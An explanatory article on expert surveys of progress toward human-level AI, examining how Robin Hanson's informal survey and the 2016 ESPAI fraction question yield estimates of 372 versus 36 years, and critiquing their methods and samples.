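# How long until AI software reaches human level? Expert surveys of past progress and the century-scale estimates drawn from them

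## What is being asked when experts estimate progress toward human-level AI?

Human-level AI is AI that can do the full range of human mental tasks about as well as people can. Forecasters have no established method for judging when it might arrive (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024), so they combine several weak ones. One is to ask AI researchers. The computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 colleagues as early as 1972, and the research group AI Impacts keeps a list of such polls, *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which had grown to 20 by January 2024.

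Two surveys on that list imply very different waits for human-level AI (HLAI). According to AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the answers that the economist Robin Hanson collected informally between 2012 and 2017 imply a median wait of 372 years from 2020, while a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers implies a median of 36 years.

The experts estimated what fraction of the way to human ability their own branch of AI had come, and AI Impacts calculated both numbers by converting those fractions into years. This method is unusual, because in most surveys experts estimate when human-level AI will arrive.

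### Asking for a date

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when AI would reach human level. Like most recent surveyors, they asked for probabilities. A single date such as "2050" is hard to interpret because the expert may mean the most likely year, the year by which the odds are even, or a year by which human-level AI is nearly certain.

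The 2016 survey, the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), asked for probabilities in two ways. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* gives the wording. Half the respondents stated how many years they expected to pass before the probability of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half stated the probability that the event would have happened in 10, 20 and 40 years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) calls these the fixed-probability and fixed-year framings. They are logically equivalent, since each picks out three points on the same curve of how the chance of the event rises over time. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, so by the experts' averaged estimates, the event is as likely as not to come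 later than that, or never.

Estimates of when AI will reach human level depend on how that level is defined. The AI Impacts surveys use two definitions. One is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are asked to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, to consider what is feasible rather than what is adopted, and to assume that scientific work continues without major disruption. This is a high bar, because a single task that machines can't do better and more cheaply is enough to delay HLMI. A machine that matched a good surgeon but cost a hundred times the surgeon's fee would not meet it.

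The other definition, full automation of labor (FAOL), concerns jobs. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL is reached when all occupations are fully automatable. The instructions about jury service and feasibility apply here too, so the machines only have to be possible to build. If a job is just a bundle of tasks, a world with HLMI already has FAOL or very nearly has it.

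*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the question tells respondents to leave deployment out. Grace and colleagues think some of their respondents may have read it the same way. The survey round that AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026 still used both the every-task definition and the all-occupations question, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

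Other surveys define human-level AI differently. Müller and Bostrom required only that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a wording the 2016 team deliberately made stricter. A 2009 poll at a conference on artificial general intelligence asked, among other things, about passing the Turing test, in which judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell them apart. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the abbreviation HLMI for both "human-level" and "high-level" machine intelligence, and the human-level version covers only *almost* all economically relevant tasks. All else being equal, an easier target should produce an earlier date, so a comparison of two surveys has to start with their definitions.

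### Asking how far a field has come

In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, Hanson asked people how far AI had come in their own specialties in the previous twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities.

The 2016 questionnaire has a more formal version. Respondents name the area of AI in which they have worked longest and say how many years they have worked in it. They then consider three levels of progress:

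- A: the state of the area when they joined it.
- B: its state today.
- C: the state at which AI software could handle the area's tasks about as well as people do.

Respondents give the distance from A to B as a percentage of the distance from A to C. In a follow-up question, they say whether progress was faster in the first or second half of the period. Hanson always used a period of twenty years, while the 2016 version uses the respondent's own time in the area, which may be three years or thirty. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the 2022 and 2023 surveys also included the fraction question.

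Level C is much easier to reach than HLMI because it requires only rough parity with people in one area, at any cost. Speech recognition researchers could reach C with a system that transcribes as well as a typist but costs more to run, and HLMI would still be about as far away as before. The date question and the fraction question therefore have different targets, so even experts with perfect foresight could give answers that imply two different years.

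Hanson described his reasoning as an "outside view" calculation, a term from the psychology of planning. An engineer estimating when a half-built dam will be ready can take the inside view by listing the remaining work, guessing how long each part will take and adding up the guesses. Or she can take the outside view by projecting from how long similar dams took, or from how fast this one has risen so far, which requires no detailed account of the work ahead.

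The fraction question is only partly an outside-view question, though. Respondents have seen the past progress that sets the pace, but level C lies in the future, and nobody can say what fraction of the progress toward it is complete without some idea of what level C is. AI Impacts similarly notes that researchers may know a great deal about what has happened in their area and still find it hard to express as a fraction.

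### From a fraction to a number of years

The step from fractions to years sometimes goes by the name of the fractional progress argument, or the extrapolation argument, as in the wiki page *Fractional progress argument for AI timelines*. The mathematics is short. Let *f* be the fraction of the distance that a field has covered and *t* the number of years it took. At a constant pace the field covers *f*/*t* of the distance each year, so

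whole journey = *t*/*f* years

time remaining = *t*/*f* − *t* years

If an expert says that her field has come 10% of the way to human level in 20 years, then at that rate getting all the way takes 20/0.10 = 200 years, which leaves 180. AI Impacts also subtracts the years between the date of the answer and 2020, so that every estimate starts from 2020. If she answered in 2016, the estimate becomes 176 years.

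| Years observed (*t*) | Fraction covered (*f*) | Whole journey | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 2,000 years | 1,980 years |
| 20 | 5% | 400 years | 380 years |
| 20 | 10% | 200 years | 180 years |
| 20 | 20% | 100 years | 80 years |
| 20 | 50% | 40 years | 20 years |
| 5 | 10% | 50 years | 45 years |

Because *f* is in the denominator, the estimate is most sensitive to errors in *f* when *f* is small. Over a twenty-year period, an expert's wavering between 50% and 55% changes the estimate by less than four years, while wavering between 5% and 10% changes it by two hundred. People who estimate percentages by feel probably can't tell 5% from 10% with much confidence. The length of the period matters just as much, since 10% in five years implies a quarter of the wait that 10% in twenty years does.

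Whether the result says anything about AI depends on three assumptions.

The formula assumes that progress can be measured on a single scale, like miles on a road, with each mile taking as long as the last. AI has no agreed unit for this. For example, a speech recognizer might have gotten 32 words in 100 wrong ten years ago and 16 today, while a human transcriber gets 4 wrong. If progress is measured in errors removed, the field has eliminated 16 of the 28 that separated it from the human, or 57%, and at the same pace has seven and a half years to go. If it is measured in halvings of the error rate, the field has made one of the three it needs (32 to 16, 16 to 8, 8 to 4), or 33%, and has twenty years to go. Both measures are reasonable, and respondents to the questionnaire choose which to use.

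Each expert judged only their own subfield, a branch of AI research such as language processing or robotic grasping. To estimate when human-level AI will arrive, AI Impacts assumes that it does so when the median subfield reaches human level, and acknowledges that this is an imperfect proxy. Suppose there were three subfields, with 50, 200 and 2,000 years to go. The median rule gives 200 years. If human-level AI needs all three, the answer is 2,000 years, and if the fastest one is enough for most purposes, it is 50. A subfield that matters may also not exist yet, in which case no one has estimated its progress. And a set of separate programs, each as good as a person at one thing, may still fall short of a single system that can combine those abilities on an unfamiliar problem.

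The formula assumes a constant pace, applying the average speed of past progress to everything that remains. If progress is speeding up, the true wait is shorter, possibly much shorter. A field that covers 10% of the distance in its first twenty years and then doubles its pace every twenty years would take under 70 years in total, while the formula gives 200. If progress is slowing down, the true wait is longer than the formula gives.

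### What goes into the pace

The last assumption raises the question of what has driven progress so far. Hardware is the physical machinery, such as chips, memory, cables and cooling. Software is the instructions and learned settings that the machinery runs. When Hanson or the 2016 team ask about human-level abilities, they mean the abilities of AI software, but those may depend heavily on the hardware it runs on.

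Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run an AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A thousand chips that each perform 10^14 operations per second will perform 10^23 operations in a million seconds (a little under twelve days). People tend to count numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a system that took 10^25 FLOP to train used two orders of magnitude more compute than one that took 10^23.

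One question in the 2016 survey starts from the premise that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, so price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, doubled about every 2.3 years. It then asks respondents to imagine a fall by a factor of only 5, "around half as far on a log scale." Equal distances on a log scale represent equal multiplications, so the halfway point to 20 is about 4.5, because multiplying by 4.5 twice gives about 20.

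A laboratory's compute depends on both price-performance and its budget. If a dollar buys 20 times as much compute as it did ten years ago and the laboratory spends five times as many dollars, its compute has grown a hundredfold.

People often use "Moore's law" as loose shorthand for all of this, but strictly it is an observation about chips. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to about every two years. For decades, more components per chip went along with cheaper calculation, so many writers also use the name for the fall in the price of computing. Engineers and manufacturers produced this trend, and no law of physics guarantees that it will continue.

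Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, so that the same result takes less compute or the same compute gives a better result. A new training method that reaches a given accuracy with half the compute has the same effect on that task as doubling the laboratory's hardware. In the 2016 questionnaire, algorithmic progress is described in terms of conceptual insights, and respondents were asked to imagine that these had come half as often.

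When an expert says "10% in twenty years", the figure includes whatever cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better methods contributed over that period. Extending it at a constant pace assumes that their combined contribution per decade will stay the same.

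## How did an informal survey lead to an estimate of two to four centuries?

Hanson recalls in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about dramatic new AI demonstrations and concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people. He quit his course and moved to Silicon Valley, where he did AI research from 1985 to 1993, first at the aerospace company Lockheed and then at NASA's Ames centre. He specialized in probability, which was very unfashionable in AI at the time. When he presented a paper in 1991, someone in the audience asked how it could be AI if it used math. Researchers who shared his interest had started their own conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), so that they had somewhere to publish.

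In 2012 Hanson went back to UAI with a paper on prediction markets, and the other talks made him think about how far the field had come in the previous 21 years. He was most impressed by a demonstration of a program that watched short videos and wrote sentences about them. Human judges looked at 2,247 pairs of video and sentence. They judged the sentence true in 26.7% of pairs, and judged that it described a salient event in the video in 7.9%. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem, with a long way still to go.

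Hanson judged that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities, at least in the areas close to probability that he knew best. He saw no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought progress could even be said to have slowed, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a large advance. A few other people at the conference who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed with him. At a constant pace, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson's own estimate was looser, at least a century and maybe many centuries.

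### Whom he asked, and about what

Hanson wrote that someone should survey senior experts in other areas of AI. In the meantime, he asked people he met the question himself, and for the next five years he added their answers to the bottom of his blog post. He met them at the Singularity Summit (a conference on the future of AI), a US National Science Foundation workshop, private events and closed academic meetings, and after his own talks.

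He wanted people with about twenty years in their field, because he thinks those who have faced the same unsolved problems for decades are the best judges of how far the field still has to go. He also wanted them to consider the field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier.

The second rule guards against a selection bias. Suppose that in 1993 a group of researchers set out to write programs that understand stories. They get almost nowhere, but one of them finds that a program can sort junk mail from real mail, and by 2013 mail filtering is a field with its own experts. Because new fields tend to form around whatever has worked, a list of fields drawn up in 2013 would include this success, while a list from 1993 would include story understanding, which made almost no progress.

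The blogger Peter McCluskey points out a drawback of the rule in Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016). Some changes in how researchers divide up AI are fads, but others reflect what they have learned. He expects many of the old subfields to be dead ends, given how immature AI was in the 1990s. Slow progress in a dead end is little help in forecasting when AI will arrive through a different approach. Hanson also didn't spell out the rule until October 2013, so some of the people he asked before then may have been thinking of their field as it stood when he asked.

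### What they answered

The table lists every answer that Hanson posted. The last column converts each fraction into years, assuming a constant pace and counting from the year of the answer.

| Respondent | Year | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years to go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and a few UAI attendees | 2012 | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
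| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| Wendy Hall | 2013 | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer | Over 1,980 |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer | 80 |
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years ago | No answer | None |
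| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Peter Norvig | 2014 | Language, search | No figure | No answer | – |
| Timothy Meese | 2014 | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Francesca Rossi | 2015 | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Margaret Boden | 2015 | None in particular | 5% | No answer | 380 |
| David Kelley | 2015 | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years | 380 |
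| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years ago, now beyond it | No answer | None |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years | 180 |
| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years | 380 |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | No answer | Over 3,980 |

Most of the answers are 5% or 10%, round figures of the kind people give in conversation, but the rest vary enormously. Taken literally, Husfeldt's answer means that programs will explain themselves as well as people do in about four thousand years. He probably meant only that his field had barely started, and the number of millennia depends on which small fraction he happened to choose to express that.

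Constraint satisfaction is at the other end. It is the problem of finding values that obey many rules at once, as in a school timetable where no teacher is in two rooms at the same time. Faltings and Kautz both thought computers had been at or above human level at this since the 1990s. Yet Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, which is at least a closely related field, said that her field had come 10% of the way to human level and that progress was slowing. The most likely explanation is that they had different things in mind. Computers have long been able to solve a well-specified timetable faster than any person, but working out the rules from a conversation with a headteacher is harder for them. If so, the answers depend as much on how each expert defined the field as on how much progress it had made.

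Norvig's reply shows the same difficulty. He agreed with Cardie about language and with Faltings, but he described progress in terms of practical uses and gave no fraction. He said speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable, while answering deeper questions was still far off. In search, he said, computers far surpassed people at finding the relevant pages and did pretty well at leaving out the irrelevant ones. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) notes next to his name that the reply is hard to fit into the framework.

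### From the answers to 372 years

AI Impacts turned the list into a single number by taking the median. The calculation for an answer of 5% in 2012 goes like this:

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years for the whole journey

400 − 20 = 380 years left in 2012

380 − 8 = 372 years left in 2020

The table is enough to reproduce the result. Leaving out Norvig and counting the UAI group once and Kautz twice gives fifteen answers. Ranked by time remaining, the two on constraint satisfaction come first because they leave no distance to cover. Next come Cardie's answer, the three answers of 10%, and the UAI group's range, which has a midpoint of 7.5%. The eighth answer, the median, is Mitchell's 5% from 2012, which gives exactly 372 years. Without the two constraint-satisfaction answers, the median would be Meese's, which gives 374.

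The median is therefore insensitive to extreme answers, so it doesn't matter whether Hall said 1%, as in AI Impacts' table, or less than 1%, as Hanson wrote. But it is quite sensitive to answers in the middle, where they jump from 5% to 10%. If Hanson had met two more experts who answered 10%, the median would have fallen on the UAI group, at about 240 years. The answers are not precise enough to justify the three digits of "372".

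### The claim in *The Age of Em*

The survey mattered to Hanson because of a book he was writing, *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), which describes an economy run by brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Engineers would scan a brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. They would need to copy how the brain's parts signal each other, but would not have to understand how it thinks. Hanson guessed that ems would be cheap enough to displace people from most jobs within perhaps a century.

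An age of em requires ems to arrive well before ordinary AI, the kind programmers build from algorithms and statistics. Hanson uses the survey to estimate how long ordinary AI will take. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog that defends the book, he writes that at past rates the typical subfield should take two to four centuries to reach human level. This range follows from the survey's figure of 5 to 10% of the distance covered in twenty years. Strictly, it includes those twenty years, but they make little difference to an estimate this long.

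Hanson then argues that an AI that can do everything people can do should take even longer. If the typical subfield needs two to four centuries, only about half of all subfields will have reached human level by then, and such an AI needs the slower half too. His argument doesn't include an estimate of how much longer this would take. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), gives its estimate for human-level AI as at least 400 years. AI Impacts' figure of 372 years covers only the median subfield, so by Hanson's reasoning it is too short for human-level AI.

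Whether the slower subfields matter depends on what "subfield" means, and McCluskey distinguishes two meanings in Bayesian Investor. A subfield may be a set of tasks, such as vision or language. An AI with human abilities needs all of those, so the median is a reasonable guide and the slower subfields may count for more. A subfield may also be a strategy for producing intelligence, in which case one success can make the rest obsolete and there is no need to wait for the median strategy. Neural networks were already replacing genetic algorithms, which breed better programs by mutation and selection, in this way. McCluskey thought that Hanson had used both meanings, with fairly similar results for each, and that this made the median somewhat more believable. But even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, McCluskey gave him only about a 15% chance of being basically right about the timing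 of ordinary AI.

### Why emulations would come first

With ems a century away and ordinary AI several centuries away, ems seem clearly set to arrive first. According to the summary of the book's chapter on brains, ordinary AI will be less than halfway to human level when they do. This holds at the slow end of Hanson's range, where a field that starts at 5% and gains 5% every twenty years will be 30% of the way after another century. A field that starts at 10% and gains 10% every twenty years will be 60% of the way, so at that rate the claim depends on the slower subfields.

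The gap between the arrival of ems and the arrival of human-level AI also determines how long the em era lasts. In a calculation on Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that AI progress keeps pace with the world economy, which doubles about every fifteen years, or twenty times in three centuries. If ems appear when ordinary AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain. He expects an em economy to double every month, so these would take ten months. But ems would typically run much faster than human brains, so they would experience each doubling as a century or more, and all ten as at least a thousand years. He expects slower hardware progress to lengthen the era further.

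The same calculation shows how much the book depends on the survey. If ordinary AI needed thirty years instead of three hundred, there would be two doublings in all, and an em era that began at the halfway point would last a month.

Hanson says that his date for ems is not essential, as long as they come before ordinary AI. But to establish that order he has to compare two estimates, and Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex sharply objects to how he arrived at them. For AI, Hanson set aside published polls of hundreds of researchers, most of whom expected human-level AI in under fifty years, and relied on informal conversations. For ems, as far as Alexander could tell, he asked no neuroscientists and cited a few enthusiastic futurists in support of "roughly a century". Alexander adds that engineers have usually built machines before they understood the biology. Cars, for example, do not have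 artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' plane did not flap its wings. Attempts to simulate even a nematode worm, which has very few neurons, had repeatedly failed.

The first of these objections seems right. Hanson could have asked neuroscientists how far brain scanning and simulation had come in twenty years, and divided in the same way. Without that, the claim that ems come first compares an extrapolation for AI software with a guess for ems.

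### Fifteen acquaintances

In a review of AI forecasts, the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy uses "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress" as an example of a sample not chosen by objective criteria. Hanson did not draw names from a list of experts, so we cannot tell who is missing. Some respondents had come to hear him speak. He had also published his own figure of 5 to 10% before he asked most of them, and he does not say whether they knew it. If they did, the cluster of answers at 5 and 10% is less independent than it looks.

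The questions varied as well. Boden answered for no particular subfield. Meese studies human vision, so it is unclear what "human-level abilities" would mean for his field. AI Impacts suspects that some of the six people with no recorded view on acceleration were never asked about it. Analogical reasoning, knowledge representation, computer-assisted training and explanation each have only one respondent. Respondents in the same subfield sometimes disagree. Faltings and Kautz agree about constraint satisfaction, but for language, Cardie's estimate of 20% implies another 80 years and Kautz's 10% implies another 180. In robotics, Legault's fraction is more than five times Dollar's, although Dollar spoke only of grasping.

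Reports of acceleration became more common as the list grew. The text of AI Impacts' 2014 page says that only one person, Dollar, had observed any, in the slowest-moving subfield. The table on the same page, which AI Impacts went on extending, marks four. Its later analysis also counts four people who saw progress speeding up, along with three who saw it holding steady and two who saw it slowing down. Of the six answers about pace that Hanson gathered up to January 2015, one reported acceleration. All three that he gathered later reported acceleration within the previous five years or less.

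If progress has been accelerating, the estimate of two to four centuries is too long. Suppose a field covered 3% of the distance in fifteen years and another 2% in the next five. An expert in that field would accurately report 5% in twenty years, and the formula would give 380 years to go. At the pace of the last five years, the remaining 95% would take under 240. McCluskey, in a later post on Bayesian Investor, called the claim that AI progress had not been accelerating one of the weakest in the book. Hanson's list can't show whether progress accelerated, because he never asked the same person twice. The people who reported a steady pace in 2012 and those who reported a faster one in 2016 worked in different fields, so their answers could differ because of the field or the year.

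## What happened when a larger survey asked the same question?

In 2016, researchers from AI Impacts, Oxford and Yale asked a larger group Hanson's question. They did so within eight weeks, so differences among the answers can't be explained by the year people were asked. They contacted 1,634 authors from the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and Grace and colleagues report that 352 (21%) responded.

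According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team wanted to estimate the date of human-level AI in three ways, in case the wording of any one question skewed the answers. For two of the estimates, they asked respondents for dates. For the third, they used Hanson's method, which they knew had produced much longer estimates of the wait than direct questions usually did.

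Only about a third of the respondents saw the fraction question. In AI Impacts' printout of the questionnaire, three blocks of questions are labeled "4 of 7", and each person apparently received one of them at random. The response counts are consistent with this. The fraction question had 111 answers, a question from the block on misunderstandings of AI had 118, and the answers to the block on the causes of progress work out to another 111 people, for a total of 340 of the 352 respondents. With random assignment, the 111 who answered the fraction question should resemble the respondents as a whole.

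### From one answer to a date

Respondents gave the distance their area had covered since they joined it (A to B) as a percentage of the distance from there to rough human ability (A to C). The median respondent had a career of six years. Suppose that someone with six years in speech recognition answered 13%. The calculation would be:

6 ÷ 0.13 = 46 years for the whole journey

46 − 6 = 40 years left in 2016

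40 − 4 = 36 years left in 2020

This invented respondent's result equals the survey's median. A colleague with twenty years in the area would have to answer 33% to get the same result.

AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers. It excluded the four that put progress at 100% or more, because it wanted to know how long the remaining areas would take. This lengthens the median wait slightly. If the four were included as the shortest waits, the median would move from the 54th of the 107 answers to the 52nd. But AI Impacts kept two such answers in Hanson's list.

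| Group | Answers | Median wait from 2020 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the area | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 20 years or more (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| Broad areas, such as "machine learning" | 69 (disputable) | 32 years | 2052 |
| Narrow areas, such as "robotics" | 70 (disputable) | 44 years | 2064 |

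The overall median is about a tenth of the 372 years estimated from Hanson's list. It also matches the median date that other respondents gave when the survey asked them directly about HLMI. Individual answers vary widely, and four imply waits of more than 1,000 years. For a researcher with ten years in an area, an answer just under 1% implies a wait that long.

### What counted as an area

Respondents named their own areas, and for many of these "human level" is hard to define. It has a fairly clear meaning for speech recognition and translation, which are tasks that people do. But the list also includes optimization, manifold learning and graphical models, which are mathematical tools with no human performance to compare against. Only four people in the whole survey answered 100% or more, even though computers can already do things in optimization that no person could attempt, such as adjusting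 millions of numbers at once to make a quantity as small as possible. Others in that area presumably had a harder target in mind, perhaps doing the work of an optimization researcher, but the survey doesn't record it.

AI Impacts' rule is to use the median subfield, but the figure of 36 years comes from the median respondent. If thirty respondents work in deep learning and one works in planning, deep learning gets thirty times the weight. Crowded areas therefore count for more, and they are often crowded because they have been doing well. All the respondents had also published at machine-learning conferences. Analogical reasoning and knowledge representation are on Hanson's list but not on this survey's, and AI Impacts warns that full human ability may need something from outside machine learning.

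AI Impacts separated people who had named the whole of machine learning, or deep learning, from people who had named a narrower area. It guessed that the broad answers would be the better guide to human-level AI. They imply a median wait of 32 years, against 44 for the narrow ones. The broad answers should imply a wait at least as long, because machine learning as a whole can't reach human level before its parts do. One possible explanation is that "deep learning" was still a new label in 2016, and people who chose it may have had short careers that coincided with a boom. The gap would then reflect how long they had worked rather than how broad their area was.

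At least one of the group sizes is also probably wrong. AI Impacts gives 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, although it used only 107. Some people could in principle belong to both groups, but the graphs suggest otherwise. Four answers in the full set exceed 1,000 years, and the captions put three in the broad group and one in the narrow group, with none counted twice. The number of people with under ten years in their area is also 69, so someone may have copied that figure into the broad count by mistake. The number of areas may contain a similar error, since AI Impacts gives it as 42 but its "complete list" has 24 different names. None of this casts doubt on the overall median, but the twelve-year gap between broad and narrow answers is too unreliable to draw conclusions from.

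The groups by time in the area do add up, since 69 and 38 make 107, and here the differences are much larger.

### Why long careers imply long waits

AI Impacts made this breakdown at Hanson's suggestion. In a February 2020 email, he pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field and proposed limiting the 2016 sample in the same way. Doing so raised the median from 36 years to 142.

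One explanation is that progress had been speeding up. Grace and colleagues report that 67% of respondents said progress in their area was faster in the second half of their time there, while about 10% said it was faster in the first half. For a respondent with the median career, this means comparing 2013–2016 with 2010–2013, a short record. Respondents also weren't asked how much faster progress had become, so their answers can't be used to correct the estimates.

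An invented field shows how acceleration separates newcomers from veterans. Its AI systems now stand at 25% of human ability, and their ability doubles every ten years. They need two more doublings, so the field will reach human level in twenty years. Every researcher in it knows these levels exactly and answers the survey honestly:

| Years in the field | Ability on joining | Share of the distance covered since | Implied wait | True wait |
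|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.7% | 8.9% | 51 years | 20 years |
| 10 | 12.5% | 14.3% | 60 years | 20 years |
| 20 | 6.25% | 20% | 80 years | 20 years |

The researcher with twenty years in the field joined when ability was at 6.25% of human level. It has since risen by 18.75 points, which is 20% of the 93.75 points that then remained. At that average pace, covering the full distance takes a hundred years, so eighty remain. Her colleague with five years in the field has seen a rise of only 7.3 points, but in a quarter of the time, so his answer implies a wait of about 51 years. Both answered correctly, but the formula gives her a longer wait because her average includes the slow early years.

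If progress is accelerating and continues to, the newcomers' estimates are closer to the truth, though still too long. AI Impacts adds that if the acceleration is temporary, the veterans' slower average may better predict later progress.

But steady acceleration of this kind is too weak to explain the survey's results. In the example, the veteran's wait is about 1.6 times the newcomer's. In the survey, the median waits, counted from 2016, when people answered, are 146 years for those with twenty years or more in the field and 28 for those with under ten, a ratio of more than five. Two people in the same field face the same remaining distance, so if they agree about how far the field has come, their waits can differ only because they averaged over different periods. The gap is largest if all the progress happened after the newcomer arrived. A newcomer with five years in the field then divides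 that progress by five and a veteran divides it by twenty, so the veteran's wait is four times as long. For acceleration to produce a ratio of five, practically all the progress the veterans saw in twenty years would have to have happened in the last four.

Some researchers may have felt that way in 2016, since neural networks had only started winning the main image-recognition contest in 2012. That explanation is less believable for machine learning as a whole, so something else probably contributed.

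### Do newcomers overrate what they have seen?

AI Impacts suggests that less experienced researchers may think recent progress is more significant than it is. Someone who joined the field in 2012 has seen only a run of successes, while someone who joined in 1990 has also seen promising methods stall and may have learned how much work remains after a good demonstration. Hanson gave a similar reason for asking only veterans. But memory could also distort the veterans' answers, because they have to recall what systems in their area could do twenty years ago, and people easily forget how poor those systems were.

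Newcomers did not predict noticeably earlier dates for HLMI, as we would expect if they were generally too optimistic about AI. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues tested whether seniority, measured in years since starting a PhD, predicted people's dates after controlling for region, citations, gender and the framing of the question. One standard deviation more seniority went with a predicted wait about 10% longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the upper end of the 95% range was only about 42% longer. Grace and colleagues also found no significant effect of time in the field on HLMI forecasts in the much larger 2023 survey.

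Experience therefore seems to matter a great deal when respondents estimate a fraction and very little when they estimate a date. That is easier to explain if newcomers and veterans hold similar views about the future but give different numbers when asked for a fraction. Accelerating progress would produce this pattern. Newcomers may still overrate recent gains in their own area, since a person can do that and still give a cautious date for machines that outperform people at everything.

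Another, less flattering possibility is that people give much the same percentage whatever period they are judging. AI Impacts doesn't list the typical fraction for each group, but its published medians allow a rough estimate. Suppose the typical respondent had worked in the area for five years in the under-ten group, thirteen in the ten-or-more group, and twenty-two in the twenty-or-more group. The medians then correspond to fractions of about 15%, 13% and 13%. In the invented field above, where everyone answered correctly, the fraction more than doubled between five years and twenty.

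The career lengths in this calculation are guesses, so it shows only that a flat pattern would fit the medians. A sudden burst of recent progress would produce such a pattern, because newcomers and veterans would have seen the same advance. A habit of answering "10 or 15%" to mean "some progress, with a long way to go" would also produce it. If the pattern comes mostly from habit, the formula converts career length into a forecast, and the result is little evidence about AI.

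Whatever the cause, the overall median of 36 years depends on who answered. Nearly two-thirds of the 107 respondents had spent less than ten years in their area. Veterans were also less likely to take part. Non-respondents averaged 11.1 years in the field and respondents 8.6, a difference Grace and colleagues describe as small but which is very unlikely to be due to chance. A sample with more veterans would probably have given a longer median, even if no one's opinion of AI had changed.

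### How much can eight veterans show?

The figure of 142 years is a median from eight people, so it is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth estimates. One person's choice between two round numbers can shift it by more than thirty years. Suppose the two people in the middle had each spent twenty years in their area and answered 15% and 10%. Their waits from 2020 would be 109 and 176 years, with a midpoint of 143. The median would have been 109 if both had answered 15%, and 176 if both had answered 10%.

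If the eight are a random sample of veteran machine-learning researchers, the range from the second-shortest wait to the second-longest has about a 93% chance of containing the true median for all such researchers. That range is likely to be wide, since one of the answers is above 1,000 years, so the median of the eight may also be far from the true median.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 38 people with at least ten years in their area have a median implied wait of 86 years, against 24 for the other 69. Those groups are large enough that a few changed answers would not close the gap. It is reasonable to conclude that longer experience went with longer implied waits in 2016, but not that the figure for veterans is 142 years rather than, say, 90 or 200.

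Experience accounts for a good part of the difference between the larger survey and Hanson's, and the rest looks smaller in percentages than in years. For a person with twenty years in the field, a wait of 142 years corresponds to an answer of about 12%, while Hanson's median respondent said 5%. That difference of seven percentage points puts the two groups of veterans 230 years apart. The groups worked in different areas and mostly answered in different years, and with eight people in one and about fifteen in the other, a gap of that size needs no special explanation.

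### The later surveys

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeats the fraction question word for word. The survey had 738 respondents, some of whom answered only part of it, and AI Impacts released the anonymized data. AI Impacts' summary of the results covers dates, risks and the causes of progress but gives no figure for the fraction of the distance covered.

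For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues report only the answers about changes of pace. Most respondents again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, a median of five years in this survey. AI Impacts' results page for the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also gives no result for the fraction question. It breaks down answers about extremely bad outcomes by whether people had spent five, ten or twenty years in their field, so the released data may allow a comparison that includes more than eight veterans. It is unclear whether the December 2024 survey kept the question.

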